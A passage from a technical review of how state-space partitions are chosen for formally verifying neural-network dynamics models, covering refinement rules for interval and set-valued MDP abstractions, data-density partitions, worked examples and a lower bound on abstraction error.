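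$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\Phi(b_i - z_i) - \Phi(a_i - z_i)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

The prediction $z$ varies over the starting cell. At each of the cell's $2^n$ corners, the linear bounds on the network give a small box, and the convex hull of these boxes contains the cell's image. To save time, Adams and colleagues usually replace the hull with a single box around it. On each axis, the probability is then highest where the prediction is closest to the centre of the target cell and lowest where it is farthest away. Finding both ends of a probability interval therefore takes a few comparisons and no optimisation.

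The noise, not the network, determines how the cells are oriented. Correlated noise would make them slanted in the original coordinates, but all three experiments used independent noise in each variable, so the cells were axis-aligned boxes.

### Which cell to split

In each round, the algorithm solves the control problem on the current IMDP. This gives every cell $q$ a lower bound $\check p(q)$ and an upper bound $\hat p(q)$ on the probability of completing the task from there. The algorithm then computes a score,

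$$\theta(q) = \bigl(\hat p(q) - \check p(q)\bigr) \sum_{a}\sum_{q'} \bigl(\hat P(q',a,q) - \check P(q',a,q)\bigr),$$

and splits a fixed number of cells with the highest scores. The sum runs over all control actions $a$ and all cells $q'$ that may lead to $q$. A cell scores highly if the outcome from it is uncertain and if many other cells may or may not lead to it, because its uncertainty then spreads to them.

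This choice is property-driven, since a new target changes $\check p$ and $\hat p$ and therefore which cells to split. An a priori rule could instead score $q$ by the total width of the probability intervals leading out of it, which shrinks as the cell gets smaller or the bounds get tighter. Dropping the first factor would not give a good a priori rule, because splitting $q$ only divides the incoming uncertainty between its two halves.

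### Which side to cut

The algorithm chooses which side of a cell to cut based on the network and the current cell, but not the task. Each linear bound maps an edge of the cell to another line segment. For each edge, the algorithm calculates how many times longer it becomes, taking the largest factor over the upper and lower bounds and over all the networks the controller can choose from. It then cuts the cell across the axis of the edge that stretches most.

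An a priori method could use this rule unchanged, but the rule can keep cutting a side that is already short enough, because an edge's stretching factor doesn't depend on its length. In the linear model from earlier, whose Jacobian has rows $(1, -4)$ and $(0.25, 1)$, edges along the first axis become 1.03 times as long and edges along the second 4.12 times. Cutting doesn't change these factors, so every cut goes across the second axis. If all cells start as squares and get the same cuts, the expected number of successors with box enclosures changes as follows.

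| Cuts per cell | Proportions | Expected successors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 21.25 |

The first two cuts reach the best proportions, and the next two undo the gain. In an IMDP, the size of the image matters more than the number of successors, but for a given cell area, the box around the image is also smallest at 4 to 1. A simple correction is to compare the lengths of the stretched edges instead of the stretch factors. At 4 to 1 the two lengths are equal, so later cuts would alternate between the axes. In a nonlinear network the slopes change as the cells shrink, so the original rule may also switch axes, but not necessarily at the right time.

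The factors also measure expansion, although Adams and colleagues introduce the rule to tighten the network bounds. As with $x_1^2 + 5x_2$ earlier, the steepest axis may not be the one that loosens the bounds, so the rule can cut the wrong side.

### Three controllers designed on a laptop

Adams and colleagues tested the method on three systems. In each, the controller switches between several networks trained on data from nonlinear systems.

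| | Car passing an obstacle | Visiting two targets | Larger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Networks to choose from | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Hidden layers × neurons | 4 × 50 | 3 × 20 | 5 × 100 |
| Final number of cells | 2,000 or 10,000 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Total time | 36 minutes | 65 seconds | 2 hours |

The paper's table of experiments lists the two-variable task first and the car second, and swaps the labels of the task formulas. The paper's figures match its text, so the table above follows the text.

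For the car, they report that the final partition has about one-fifth as many states as a uniform grid at the finest resolution reached. They also mention 10,000 states, but it is unclear whether this refers to their partition or to the uniform grid. Memory use can fall by more than a factor of five, because with Gaussian noise the IMDP needs a probability interval for every pair of cells, so one-fifth as many cells means one twenty-fifth as many intervals.

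However, they calculated the size of the uniform grid without running it. A grid that fine everywhere would probably give tighter bounds than the nonuniform partition, so a coarser uniform grid might match the partition's accuracy. At equal accuracy, the saving in cells is therefore probably at most fivefold. Many of the small cells also lay around the corners of the obstacle. Their placement depends on the task as well as the network, so an a priori partition could not have put them there.

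The five-variable result is the most impressive, because a uniform grid with 15,000 cells would have fewer than seven intervals per axis. The high noise level helps to explain it. Each variable's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the state space has a volume of about 14,700 when lengths are measured in standard deviations, so an average cell is about one standard deviation long on each side. If the noise were half as large, covering the state space with cells of the same size relative to the noise would take about 470,000 cells.

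Adams and colleagues also say that the controller becomes optimal on an infinitely fine grid. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) shows that interval MDPs in general lack this guarantee. It proves that refinement leads to an optimal controller under a condition called vanishing ambiguity. Set-valued MDPs, a richer kind of model, satisfy this condition. These results do not refute the claim for Gaussian noise, because Gaussian densities change smoothly and the total width of the intervals leading out of a cell therefore shrinks with the cell.

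### The same method on uniform grids

Two later works applied the method to neural models of a cart with a pole, without refining the grid. In *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions*, a master's thesis at Delft supervised by Adams and Laurenti, ten Voorde (2024) trained three networks to predict the motion of the cart and pole, one for each of three controllers. All three controllers balance the pole, but one also pushes the cart to one side, another pushes it to the other side, and the third does neither. A higher-level controller had to reach a target region by switching between these three.

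The grid had $16 \times 16 \times 10 \times 10 = 25{,}600$ cells. Building the abstraction for all three networks took 77 minutes. Enclosing the images took 6 of those minutes, and computing the probability intervals took almost all the rest.

ten Voorde shows the results for a slice of cells with low velocities. The method could not certify any of these cells as reaching the target with a probability of at least 0.95. In a test with a single network, simulations from many of the same cells almost always succeeded, so the failure came from the abstraction. In the switching test, the resulting controller also performed badly. Its simulated success rate on the network was at most 0.37 in any cell of the slice, and it switched between networks erratically.

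ten Voorde points to loose enclosures of position and angle and to the coarse grid. The noise level suggests a further reason. The noise stands for the networks' prediction errors, which were small, so the sides of the cells in the switching test were between 36 and 107 standard deviations long. A prediction then falls almost certainly in one particular cell, but which one depends on the starting point. Many probability intervals therefore run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and the IMDP tells the checker little more than an ordinary graph would. A more accurate network would have even less noise, so cells of the same size would be even coarser by this measure.

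*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) compares Adams and colleagues' method with a new one on another neural cart-pole model. Both methods used the same uniform grid of 192,000 cells. The new method requires a grid and independent noise in each variable. For each starting cell and action, it stores one list of probability intervals per axis instead of an interval for every destination cell.

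| | Intervals per axis | Intervals per destination cell |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build the abstraction | 236 s | 42,326 s |
| Time to compute the controller and its guarantee | 551 s | 3.8 s |
| Memory | 611 MB | 1,591 MB |
| Average guaranteed probability of staying safe | 0.004 | 0.000 |

The new method cut the total time from almost 12 hours to 13 minutes, but neither guarantee was useful. On average, the upper and lower bounds on the probability of staying safe were more than 0.7 apart.

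This storage format weakens the case for nonuniform cells, because a grid with $N$ cells in $n$ dimensions needs about $nN^{1+1/n}$ intervals per action, while a general partition can need $N^2$. If the car's uniform grid has 50,000 cells, it needs 5.5 million intervals per action, compared with 100 million for a nonuniform partition of 10,000 cells. Computing a controller is still faster with the nonuniform partition, because the time grows roughly with the square of the number of cells. The work lists its restriction to grids as a limitation, because nonuniform partitions have helped elsewhere.

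### Cells chosen by data density

Yang and colleagues choose cells from simulated trajectories, with the aim of making a network's behaviour understandable as well as verifying it. They use Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of sampled states in cell $i$. Suppose a cell contains a share $p$ of all samples, and a cut puts a fraction $s$ of them in one half. The entropy then rises by

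$$\Delta H = p\,\bigl(-s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)\bigr).$$

The factor in brackets is 1 if the halves contain equally many samples and 0 if one half is empty. Their bisection rule, called maximum-entropy partitioning, keeps a cut if this rise exceeds a threshold. Small cells therefore occur mostly where trajectories spend most of their time.

They trained one network for each of two handwritten shapes, with 20 ReLU neurons each, and generated 20 random trajectories to choose the cells. This gave 28 cells for one shape and 27 for the other. A reachability tool computed the transitions, and a model checker then checked properties such as whether some path leads from a starting cell to a given later cell.

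Data density is a poor substitute for sensitivity. In the four-cell model, every trajectory reaches 2.9 within two steps and stays there. If we sample trajectories of 400 states from random starting points, only about 0.15% of the samples lie in the left half of the state space, $[0,2)$. Cutting at 2 raises the entropy by 0.016, so with the threshold of 0.04 used in a later paper by the same researchers, the algorithm would reject this cut and return a single cell. Yet the left half contains all the states where the model has a nonzero slope.

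The same can happen in other models, because trajectories gather where a model contracts distances or moves slowly and thin out where it expands them. Density is still useful as a weight. If we want enclosures to be narrow on average over the states that trajectories visit, the best side length for a cubic cell is proportional to $(\rho L)^{-1/(n+1)}$, where $\rho$ is the density of samples and $L$ is the local Lipschitz constant. An entropy rule in effect leaves $L$ out of this formula.

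### Self-loops removed on the evidence of samples

Self-loops can create spurious paths, so Yang and colleagues want to keep one only if its cell contains an invariant set, a set of states that trajectories never leave. To remove self-loops, they assume that no sampled trajectory has more than 100 states in a cell without an invariant set.

The assumption implies that a cell contains an invariant set if some trajectory has more than 100 states there. Deleting a self-loop requires the converse, that a cell contains no invariant set if every sampled trajectory leaves it quickly. This is often false. If $x' = 1.1x$ on the cell $[-1,1]$, the state 0 never moves, so the cell contains an invariant set. But a trajectory that starts elsewhere has more than 100 states in the cell only if it starts within about 0.00007 of zero. The chance that any of 20 random trajectories does so is about 0.15%.

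Removing a self-loop can also make a statement about the next step false, even if every trajectory eventually leaves the cell. Without self-loops, a step in the graph means a move to a new cell, which may take the model several time steps. For example, Yang and colleagues verified that every trajectory from a starting cell is in a particular other cell one step later. If the program had deleted a self-loop at the starting cell, the network could still be in that cell after one step.

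### Later work on handwriting models

*Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (Yang, Mo and Xiang, 2024) uses the same entropy rule to train the model and to abstract it. The method divides the data into regions and merges two regions if one small network predicts both well enough. In one example, merging reduced 37 regions to 12, each with its own network of 20 neurons.

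For the four shapes in their tables, training was 21 to 49 times as fast as with a single network of 200 neurons, but the prediction error was 3.8 to 5.2 times as large. If a proof has to cover the physical system, a larger model error adds transitions, so faster training can make the abstraction worse.

Running the entropy rule again on trajectories of the combined model gave 11 cells for the finite abstraction. A cell may overlap several regions, so the program cuts it along the region borders, encloses the image of each piece using that region's network, and takes the union of the enclosures. The merging test might also help choose cells for an abstraction, since it depends on how complicated the dynamics are, not on how often trajectories visit a region.

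The journal article *Neural transition system abstraction for neural network dynamical system models* (2025) applies the approach to a magnetic levitation model and to handwriting.

### Cells in a learned latent space

In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) reduce the number of variables before choosing cells. They train an encoder network to compress the state to two variables, then learn the dynamics in those variables with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty. A neural network helps determine which states the Gaussian process treats as similar.

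Several original states can have the same compressed state but different successors. The latent dynamics must therefore map a point to a set of possible next points, and even very small cells may have several real successors. The training loss penalises the size of these sets. It also includes terms that stop the encoder from mapping everything to one point, which would make the sets small but useless.

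Reed and colleagues tried to prove that each system reaches a goal without entering unsafe regions. The table gives averages over five trials.

| Original system | Time to build the abstraction | Share of latent space verified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 495 s | 99.999% |
| 6 variables | 1,817 s | 100% |
| 6 variables, with an obstacle | 4,227 s | 47% |
| 26 variables | 6,239 s | 48% |

The 26 variables are a robot's two position coordinates and 24 distance readings, which its neural controller uses to steer around obstacles. Because the readings depend on the position, two latent variables can describe the system well. A system with 26 independent variables would be much harder to compress.

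On the three-variable system, an abstraction of the original space failed when the dynamics were learned from data. Uncertainty about the slow variables added self-loops, so the graph contained paths that never reached the goal. With known dynamics, the goal could be verified for every starting state in the same space, so the failure came from model uncertainty and not from the number of dimensions alone. The encoder avoided this failure by mixing slow and fast variables, which made states leave their cells sooner. On the six-variable system, a coarse abstraction of the original space had more cells than the latent abstraction, but after 3,064 seconds it had verified the goal only for states already in the goal region.

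These comparisons show the value of choosing good coordinates but don't test nonuniform cells. The guarantees hold with at least 99.99% confidence, assuming there are enough data to learn an accurate similarity measure.

Two other methods split cells in related settings. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) divides each cell into temporary pieces, computes probability intervals for each piece, and combines them without adding states to the IMDP. The controller can choose different inputs in different pieces, but more pieces take more computing time. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) splits sets of states within a fixed computing budget, but its learned network predicts camera images from the state rather than predicting the next state.

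### Training a controller on fixed cells

One can also fix the cells first and train a controller that is constant on each of them, rather than fit cells to a trained network. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) did this for four classical control problems and reports performance comparable to ordinary training. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) adds an input layer that maps all states in a cell to the same value, so the network provably gives one action per cell. The verifier then evaluates the controller once per cell and needs no bounds on its neurons. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses such cells to repair unsafe controllers, because changing the action in one cell leaves the others unchanged. The method still has to enclose the motion of the physical system,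 whose equations are known, and split the resulting sets wherever they cross cell boundaries.

The same trick would not help much with a dynamics model, because designers can choose a simpler controller but can't simplify the physical system being modeled. If a model is constant on each cell, every cell has a single next state and the graph is deterministic. But the physical system still sends different points of the cell to different places, so the model's error has to cover that spread. In the four-cell example, suppose the original $f$ is the physical system. The best constant prediction for cell $A$ is 2.1, with an error of up to 0.4. Allowing for that error gives the range from 1.7 to 2.5, which is the original image, so $A$ has the same two successors as before.

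### Comparisons at equal accuracy

None of these studies compares nonuniform cells with a uniform grid at equal accuracy on a trained dynamics model. The closest evidence comes from neural controllers for systems with known dynamics, where ReachMM-CG outperformed uniform splitting and Katz and colleagues needed about 5% as many cells as the finest uniform grid.

A direct test would be easy on the handwriting models. A single hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons divides the plane into at most 211 affine regions, so a program can compute the exact image of every cell by treating each region separately. It could then count real and spurious transitions for the 28 data-driven cells and for a 4 by 7 grid. For the car, a test could run increasingly fine uniform grids until one certifies as much of the state space as the nonuniform partition, then compare the number of cells and the total computing time,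 including refinement.

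## What do nonuniform cells cost, and what can no choice of cells avoid?

A nonuniform partition can have fewer cells than a grid and still have more transitions or take longer to search. The number of cells limits how accurate even the best partition can be, and in models with noise, some of the inaccuracy does not come from the cells.

### Transitions between large and small cells

The number of successors of a cell is roughly the volume of its image times the density of cells where the image lands. If a large cell in two dimensions maps into a region whose cells have sides a quarter as long, its image can meet up to 16 times as many cells as it would among cells of its own size. The factor is lower for small images, because a cell counts in full even if the image overlaps only part of it. By the counting argument used earlier, an image of width $w$ meets $(w/h' + 1)^n$ cells of side $h'$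 on average.

In this example, the model only shifts states, and the cells are either large, with side 1, or small, with side 1/4. The last column of the table shows how precisely the graph predicts the next state.

| Starting cells | Cells where the images land | Transitions per unit of starting area | Area covered by one cell's successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4 | 4 |
| Large | Small | 25 | 1.56 |
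| Small | Large | 25 | 1.56 |
| Small | Small | 64 | 0.25 |

Refining both ends of the transitions multiplies their number by 16 and makes the prediction 16 times as precise. Refining only one end multiplies their number by 6.25 but makes the prediction only 2.6 times as precise.

The same argument gives the best ratio between the two sizes. If the model stretches a cell of side $h$ by a factor $L$ and the image lands among cells of side $h'$, the successors cover a width of $Lh + h'$ along each axis. In one dimension, there are $(Lh + h')/(hh')$ transitions per unit of length. If $Lh + h'$ is fixed, this number is smallest when $h' = Lh$, so cells should be about as wide as the images that land in them.

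The earlier rule $h = \epsilon/L$ doesn't account for this, which is why images that landed in sensitive regions overlapped so many cells. Cells can't always be matched to incoming images. At a fixed point where the model doubles distances, a cell's image lies in the same place as the cell but is twice as wide, so no choice of cell width can match it. The matching rule works best where trajectories pass through once and don't return.

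### Storing and searching the cells

A program that makes cells by repeated cuts can store them as a tree. Making $N$ cells requires $N - 1$ cuts, so the tree takes little memory compared with the transitions.

The larger drawback of mixed cell sizes is that successors no longer form a regular block. On a uniform grid, the cells that meet a box are all those between two opposite corner cells, so a program can store those two instead of the whole list. For the optimised double-pendulum grid of Weber and colleagues, storing two four-byte indices for each cell and input would take 7.7 GB instead of 134 GB. A search that works backwards from a target may still need lists of predecessors, however. With mixed cell sizes, a program must follow every branch of the tree that overlaps the box. It can store the cells it finds, which takes memory, or store the box and repeat the search whenever it needs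 the successors, which takes time.

Some tools compress the whole graph into a binary decision diagram (BDD), a structure that stores a set of bit strings by sharing their common parts. On a grid, the bits can be each cell's coordinates in binary, but a partition with cells of mixed sizes needs another code. *Nonuniform abstractions, refinement and controller synthesis with novel BDD encodings* (2018) develops such codes for control problems with known dynamics, and lists both the number of cells and the representation of the graph as factors in scalability.

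Uniform grids also make it easier to exploit symmetry. A car's motion, for example, does not depend on where the car is. *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (2024) computes reachable sets only for cells on a lower-dimensional slice of the grid, then transforms those sets to get the rest. On a grid with 100 by 100 positions, one computation for each heading interval and input can replace 10,000.

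Nonuniform cells keep part of this saving. If each side can have six different lengths, there are at most 36 shapes in the two position variables, and fewer than twice as many heading intervals as on the finest grid. This requires fewer than 72 computations for each one on the uniform grid, still far below 10,000. But the cells around a shifted enclosure differ from place to place, so the program must search for each cell's successors separately. The saving also depends on an exact symmetry, which a neural dynamics model has only if its design enforces one, for instance by predicting the car's displacement from its heading and speed alone.

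Using several grids with different cell sizes is one way to keep the advantages of grids. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018) uses layers of uniform grids, each with cells twice as wide as those of the layer below, and controls the system on coarse layers wherever possible. The time step also doubles with each coarser layer, which helps states leave a large cell within one step. The method produces a set of controllers, each working on a single layer.

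A neural dynamics model has a fixed time step, so the program has to run the network twice for each step in a layer with a doubled time step. The bounds on two steps are usually looser than those on one. Building every layer in full would also take more cells than building the finest grid alone, about a third more in two dimensions and 7% more in four. Layers therefore save work only if the program builds the fine layers only where it needs them.

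### An abstraction as a lossy code

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer prove a limit that applies to every partition. They treat an abstraction as a lossy code for trajectories of $l$ states. The encoder maps a trajectory to the cell that contains its first state, so there are $N$ possible codes. The decoder returns every path of $l$ cells that the graph allows from that cell, and these paths define a set of possible trajectories. Since the abstraction is sound, this set contains the true trajectory, along with many others.

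The error for one trajectory is the squared distance to the farthest trajectory in the decoder's set, divided by $l$. Let $D$ be the average of this error over all starting states. For a model with $n$ state variables, one form of their bound is

$$D \ge K N^{-2/n}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{l\,c^{2/n}}\left[\frac{n}{2e}\left(\frac{e^{h}}{\Gamma(1+n/2)}\right)^{2/n} + e^{2h_\infty/n}\right],$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The entropy $h$ measures how widely the trajectories spread out among all possible sequences of $l$ states. The related quantity $h_\infty$ depends only on where they are most concentrated. The constant $c$ limits how much of the set of trajectories fits into a small ball. For an affine model, it is at most the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions.

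The first term in the brackets bounds the distance from the true trajectory to the centre of the decoder's set, and it also occurs in ordinary compression. The second term bounds the size of that set. It arises because an abstraction has to return every possible trajectory instead of a single best guess.

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer work through the doubling map, $x' = 2x \bmod 1$ on $[0,1]$, which doubles the state and drops the integer part. The map is chaotic because small differences between states double at every step. Its three-state trajectories are the points $(x, 2x, 4x)$, with integer parts dropped, and they form four parallel line segments inside a cube. Along each segment, the point moves $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2 + 4^2} = \sqrt{21}$ times as far as $x$ does. Since $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the segments have a total length of $\sqrt{21} \approx 4.58$.

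If all starting states are equally likely, the trajectories are spread evenly along this length, so their entropy is the logarithm of the length, $\log\sqrt{21} \approx 1.52$. The starting state alone has length 1 and entropy 0. Each further step roughly doubles the length and so adds about $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the entropy.

Because the spread is even, $h_\infty$ equals $h$. With many cells we can use $c = 2$, the length of a straight line through the center of a ball of radius 1, measured inside the ball. The bound then becomes $D \ge 2.16/N^2$.

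Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer also construct an optimal partition for this map, and it is a uniform grid. If $N$ is a power of two and at least 4, the grid's average error for three-state trajectories is $4.08/N^2$, which agrees with their finding that the bound is consistently about half the optimum. Although the map is chaotic, it stretches distances by the same factor everywhere, so nonuniform cells have no advantage here.

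### Halving the distance takes 2ⁿ times as many cells

$D$ is a squared distance, so the typical distance $\sqrt{D}$ falls no faster than $N^{-1/n}$. Near the bound, halving this distance takes about $2^n$ times as many cells, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions, 16 in four and 64 in six.

The bound does not depend on the shapes of the cells, and Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer show that it also covers abstractions with overlapping cells. It holds even if every image is exact, so it would still apply with a better network verifier. Well-chosen cells can bring an abstraction closer to the bound, but they can't change the exponent. The cap on savings from grading, derived earlier for one particular rule, is a similar kind of limit.

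Another experiment gives an upper limit on how much a better choice of cells could help on a less regular system. It uses a polynomial model with three state variables, uniform grids with 10 to 100 cells per axis, and interval arithmetic for the transitions. The measured error was generally about 100 times the lower bound. Since the bound on $D$ falls as $N^{-2/3}$, an ideal partition could reduce the number of cells by a factor of at most $100^{3/2} = 1{,}000$ at the same error. The achievable reduction is probably much smaller, because part of the gap comes from loose interval enclosures and part from the bound itself, which may be unattainable.

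The entropy is easy to estimate for a trained network. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the function that turns a starting state into its whole trajectory, then

$$h = h_0 + \frac12 \int p(x)\,\log\det\bigl(J(x)^\top J(x)\bigr)\,dx,$$

where $p$ is the density of starting states and $h_0$ is its entropy. For the polynomial model, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer computed this from 10,000 samples with automatic differentiation, which works on networks too. The formula allows functions with kinks, so it covers ReLU models. The other two quantities are harder. $h_\infty$ depends on an extreme value that samples can miss, and the certified value of $c$ grows with the Lipschitz constant, which makes the bound weak for models that stretch a lot.

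### What the limit leaves open

The error is averaged over time as well as over starting states, which makes some systems look easy to abstract. Suppose all trajectories approach the origin, and a function $V$ of the state falls to at most $a < 1$ times its previous value at every step. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer divide the space into $N$ nested rings around a core, along the level sets of $V$. Every trajectory reaches the core within $N$ steps. As the horizon grows, the error tends to at most $4a^N r^2$, where $r$ sets the size of the region. With $a = 0.5$ and ten rings, the square root of this bound is a distance of about $0.06r$, using 11 cells in any number of dimensions.

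This doesn't contradict the bound, since $K$ can go to zero as $l$ grows. But each ring contains states on all sides of the origin, so we can't use this partition to prove that a trajectory gets past an obstacle on its way to the origin. For any fixed horizon, halving the error still requires $2^n$ times as many cells.

An average over the state space can also be the wrong measure for a proof. Three cells were enough to prove that the four-cell model never enters $D$, although they predict the state poorly. The theorem does not imply that proving any particular property requires many cells.

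The theorem also covers only deterministic systems without inputs. It therefore does not apply when a controller steers the states of a cell back together, as in Calbert and colleagues' work with ellipsoidal cells.

### When refinement converges for models with noise

The convergence result mentioned earlier, from *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, depends on what Gracia and Lahijanian call vanishing ambiguity. For each cell and action, the abstraction allows a set of probability distributions over the next cell. They measure the size of this set with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Ambiguity vanishes if the size of the largest such set goes to zero as the size of the largest cell does. Both ends of the guaranteed range then converge to the best achievable probability, and an algorithm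 that keeps refining the cells until the range is narrower than a chosen $\varepsilon$ always stops.

The theorem places almost no restriction on the shapes of the cells. Each region that matters to the task must be a union of cells, and the partition in one round may depend on the results of the previous round. But every cell must eventually shrink. Most nonuniform partitions reduce the number of cells by keeping some of them permanently large, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those partitions.

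A set-valued MDP meets the condition. To build one, a program divides the range of the noise into pieces and, for each piece, encloses the next states that a cell can reach. If a piece has probability $P$, the model moves with probability $P$ to the set of cells that intersect its enclosure, and an adversary then picks the worst cell in that set. If the noise pieces shrink along with the cells, the ambiguity is at most $(4L + 2)\eta$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and $\eta$ is half the diameter of the largest cell. Every ReLU or tanh network has a finite $L$.

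Interval MDPs built from the same enclosures can fail to converge. Suppose that half of the noise sends a cell into the goal, and that every enclosure meets at least two cells:

1. No enclosure fits inside a single cell, so the lower bound on the probability of reaching any particular cell is zero.
2. Each noise piece that leads into the goal counts towards the upper bounds of at least two goal cells. The upper bounds of all the goal cells therefore add up to at least $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.
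3. The intervals then allow the goal to have any probability from 0 to 1, although the true value is 0.5.

Making all the cells smaller doesn't help if the enclosures still cross cell boundaries, just as it didn't reduce the number of successors per cell earlier. Gracia and Lahijanian prove this for uniform partitions and argue without proof that it would also hold for nonuniform ones. The problem doesn't affect the Gaussian intervals of Adams and colleagues.

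In an experiment on regulating a room's temperature, the set-valued model had narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds to within 2% by the eighth round, with 1,280 cells and 256 noise pieces. The interval model's results did not improve with refinement.

### Inaccuracy that comes from the interval model

In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian compare the set-valued and interval models on identical cells, using uniform grids and systems with known dynamics. They also prove that, for the same cells and noise pieces, the set-valued model never gives a wider range than the interval model. The gap in the table is the average difference between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success.

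| System | Cells | Model | Average gap | Total time (min) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 variables | 2,026 | Interval | 0.064 | 2.8 | 0.076 |
| | 2,026 | Set-valued | 0.033 | 1.8 | 0.043 |
| | 5,626 | Interval | 0.048 | 19.3 | 0.577 |
| Unicycle, 3 variables | 27,001 | Interval | 0.497 | 13.3 | 0.554 |
| | 27,001 | Set-valued | 0.260 | 27.9 | 0.962 |
| Temperature in 4 rooms | 20,737 | Interval | 0.150 | 1.9 | 0.200 |
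| | 20,737 | Set-valued | 0.021 | 7.4 | 0.544 |

On the two-variable unicycle, changing the model reduced the gap more than using 2.8 times as many cells, and took less than a tenth of the time. On the four rooms, the same change removed 86% of the interval model's gap without moving any cell boundaries. In higher dimensions, the new model needs more time and memory, because the groups of cells overlap more and the program has to store each group.

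The noise pieces also cause inaccuracy. On the three-variable unicycle, increasing their number from 37 to 101 lowered the interval model's gap from 0.885 to 0.497, again with the same cells. A refinement rule that uses only the gap could waste cells by splitting them in response to either problem.

### One partition for many properties, or one for each?

The main advantage of a priori splitting is that we can build the abstraction once and reuse it. How much time this saves depends on which step is slow. In the cart-pole comparison described earlier, the method with an interval for every pair of cells spent almost all its time building the abstraction, so a second task would take little additional time. On the three-variable unicycle, the set-valued abstraction took 3.5 minutes to build and 24 minutes to solve, so reusing it would save only about an eighth of the time for each new task.

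An a priori partition has the disadvantage of containing cells and transitions that are unnecessary for a given property. *Integrated symbolic control design for nonlinear systems with infinite states specifications* (2010) measured this by comparing a full construction with one guided by the specification from the start. In its examples, the guided construction kept between 53% and 100% of the states but only 2% to 5% of the transitions, so most of the waste was in transitions. Some of the unnecessary transitions were probably due to control inputs that the final controller never uses, and a model without inputs has no such transitions.

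With property-driven refinement, the number of cells can also grow more slowly with dimension. For example, a program that finds all the states from which a model stays safe can often classify a cell while it is still large, but it must keep dividing the cells that cross the boundary between safe and unsafe starting states. If this boundary is a smooth surface, halving the sides of the cells along it multiplies their number by about $2^{n-1}$ instead of $2^n$. In four dimensions, five halvings multiply the number of cells by about a million over the whole space, but only by about 33,000 along a surface. This is consistent with the theorem of Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, because such a partition is inaccurate almost everywhere. The advantage shrinks if the model folds the boundary so often that it comes close to most states, as a chaotic model may do.

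A property also determines when to stop splitting cells. *Robustly Complete Synthesis of Memoryless Controllers for Nonlinear Systems with Reach-and-Stay Specifications* (2018) splits boxes while searching for a controller that reaches a target and stays there. The result is a nonuniform list of boxes, each with control values that work throughout the box. "Robustly complete" means that the search succeeds whenever the task would still be possible under some small disturbance. An a priori rule can't guarantee this, because it has to stop splitting before anyone knows how much accuracy the task requires.

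Banse, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven abstractions via adaptive refinements and a Kantorovich metric*, describe a method between the two. The user names the regions to tell apart, such as "inside $D$" and "outside $D$", but not the property. A cell consists of all the states that will visit the same regions, in the same order, over the next few steps. The algorithm then refines the partition as follows:

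1. Build a Markov chain on the current cells.
2. For each cell in turn, split it by looking one step further ahead, and build a trial chain.
3. Measure how far each trial chain is from the current one, giving more weight to differences that appear in early steps.
4. Keep the split that changes the chain most, and repeat until the budget runs out or every transition has probability 0 or 1.

In their example, this gave a better abstraction than looking equally far ahead everywhere, with four cells in both cases. However, the method needs a trial chain for every cell in every round, and Banse and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. For a neural dynamics model, one could estimate these probabilities from simulations, use them to choose the cells, and then compute sound transitions separately.

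One can also start from an a priori partition and add property-driven splits as new properties need checking. In a deterministic abstraction, a new split can't break an earlier safety proof as long as each piece's enclosure lies inside the original cell's enclosure, because every path in the new graph then corresponds to a path in the old one.

Gracia and Lahijanian warn that refining the partition of an interval MDP can loosen the guaranteed range. If a cut splits a goal cell and runs through the middle of the enclosures that reach it, both halves get a lower probability bound of zero, so a split made for one property can ruin the guarantee for another. A set-valued MDP avoids this by tracking the combined probability of the two halves.
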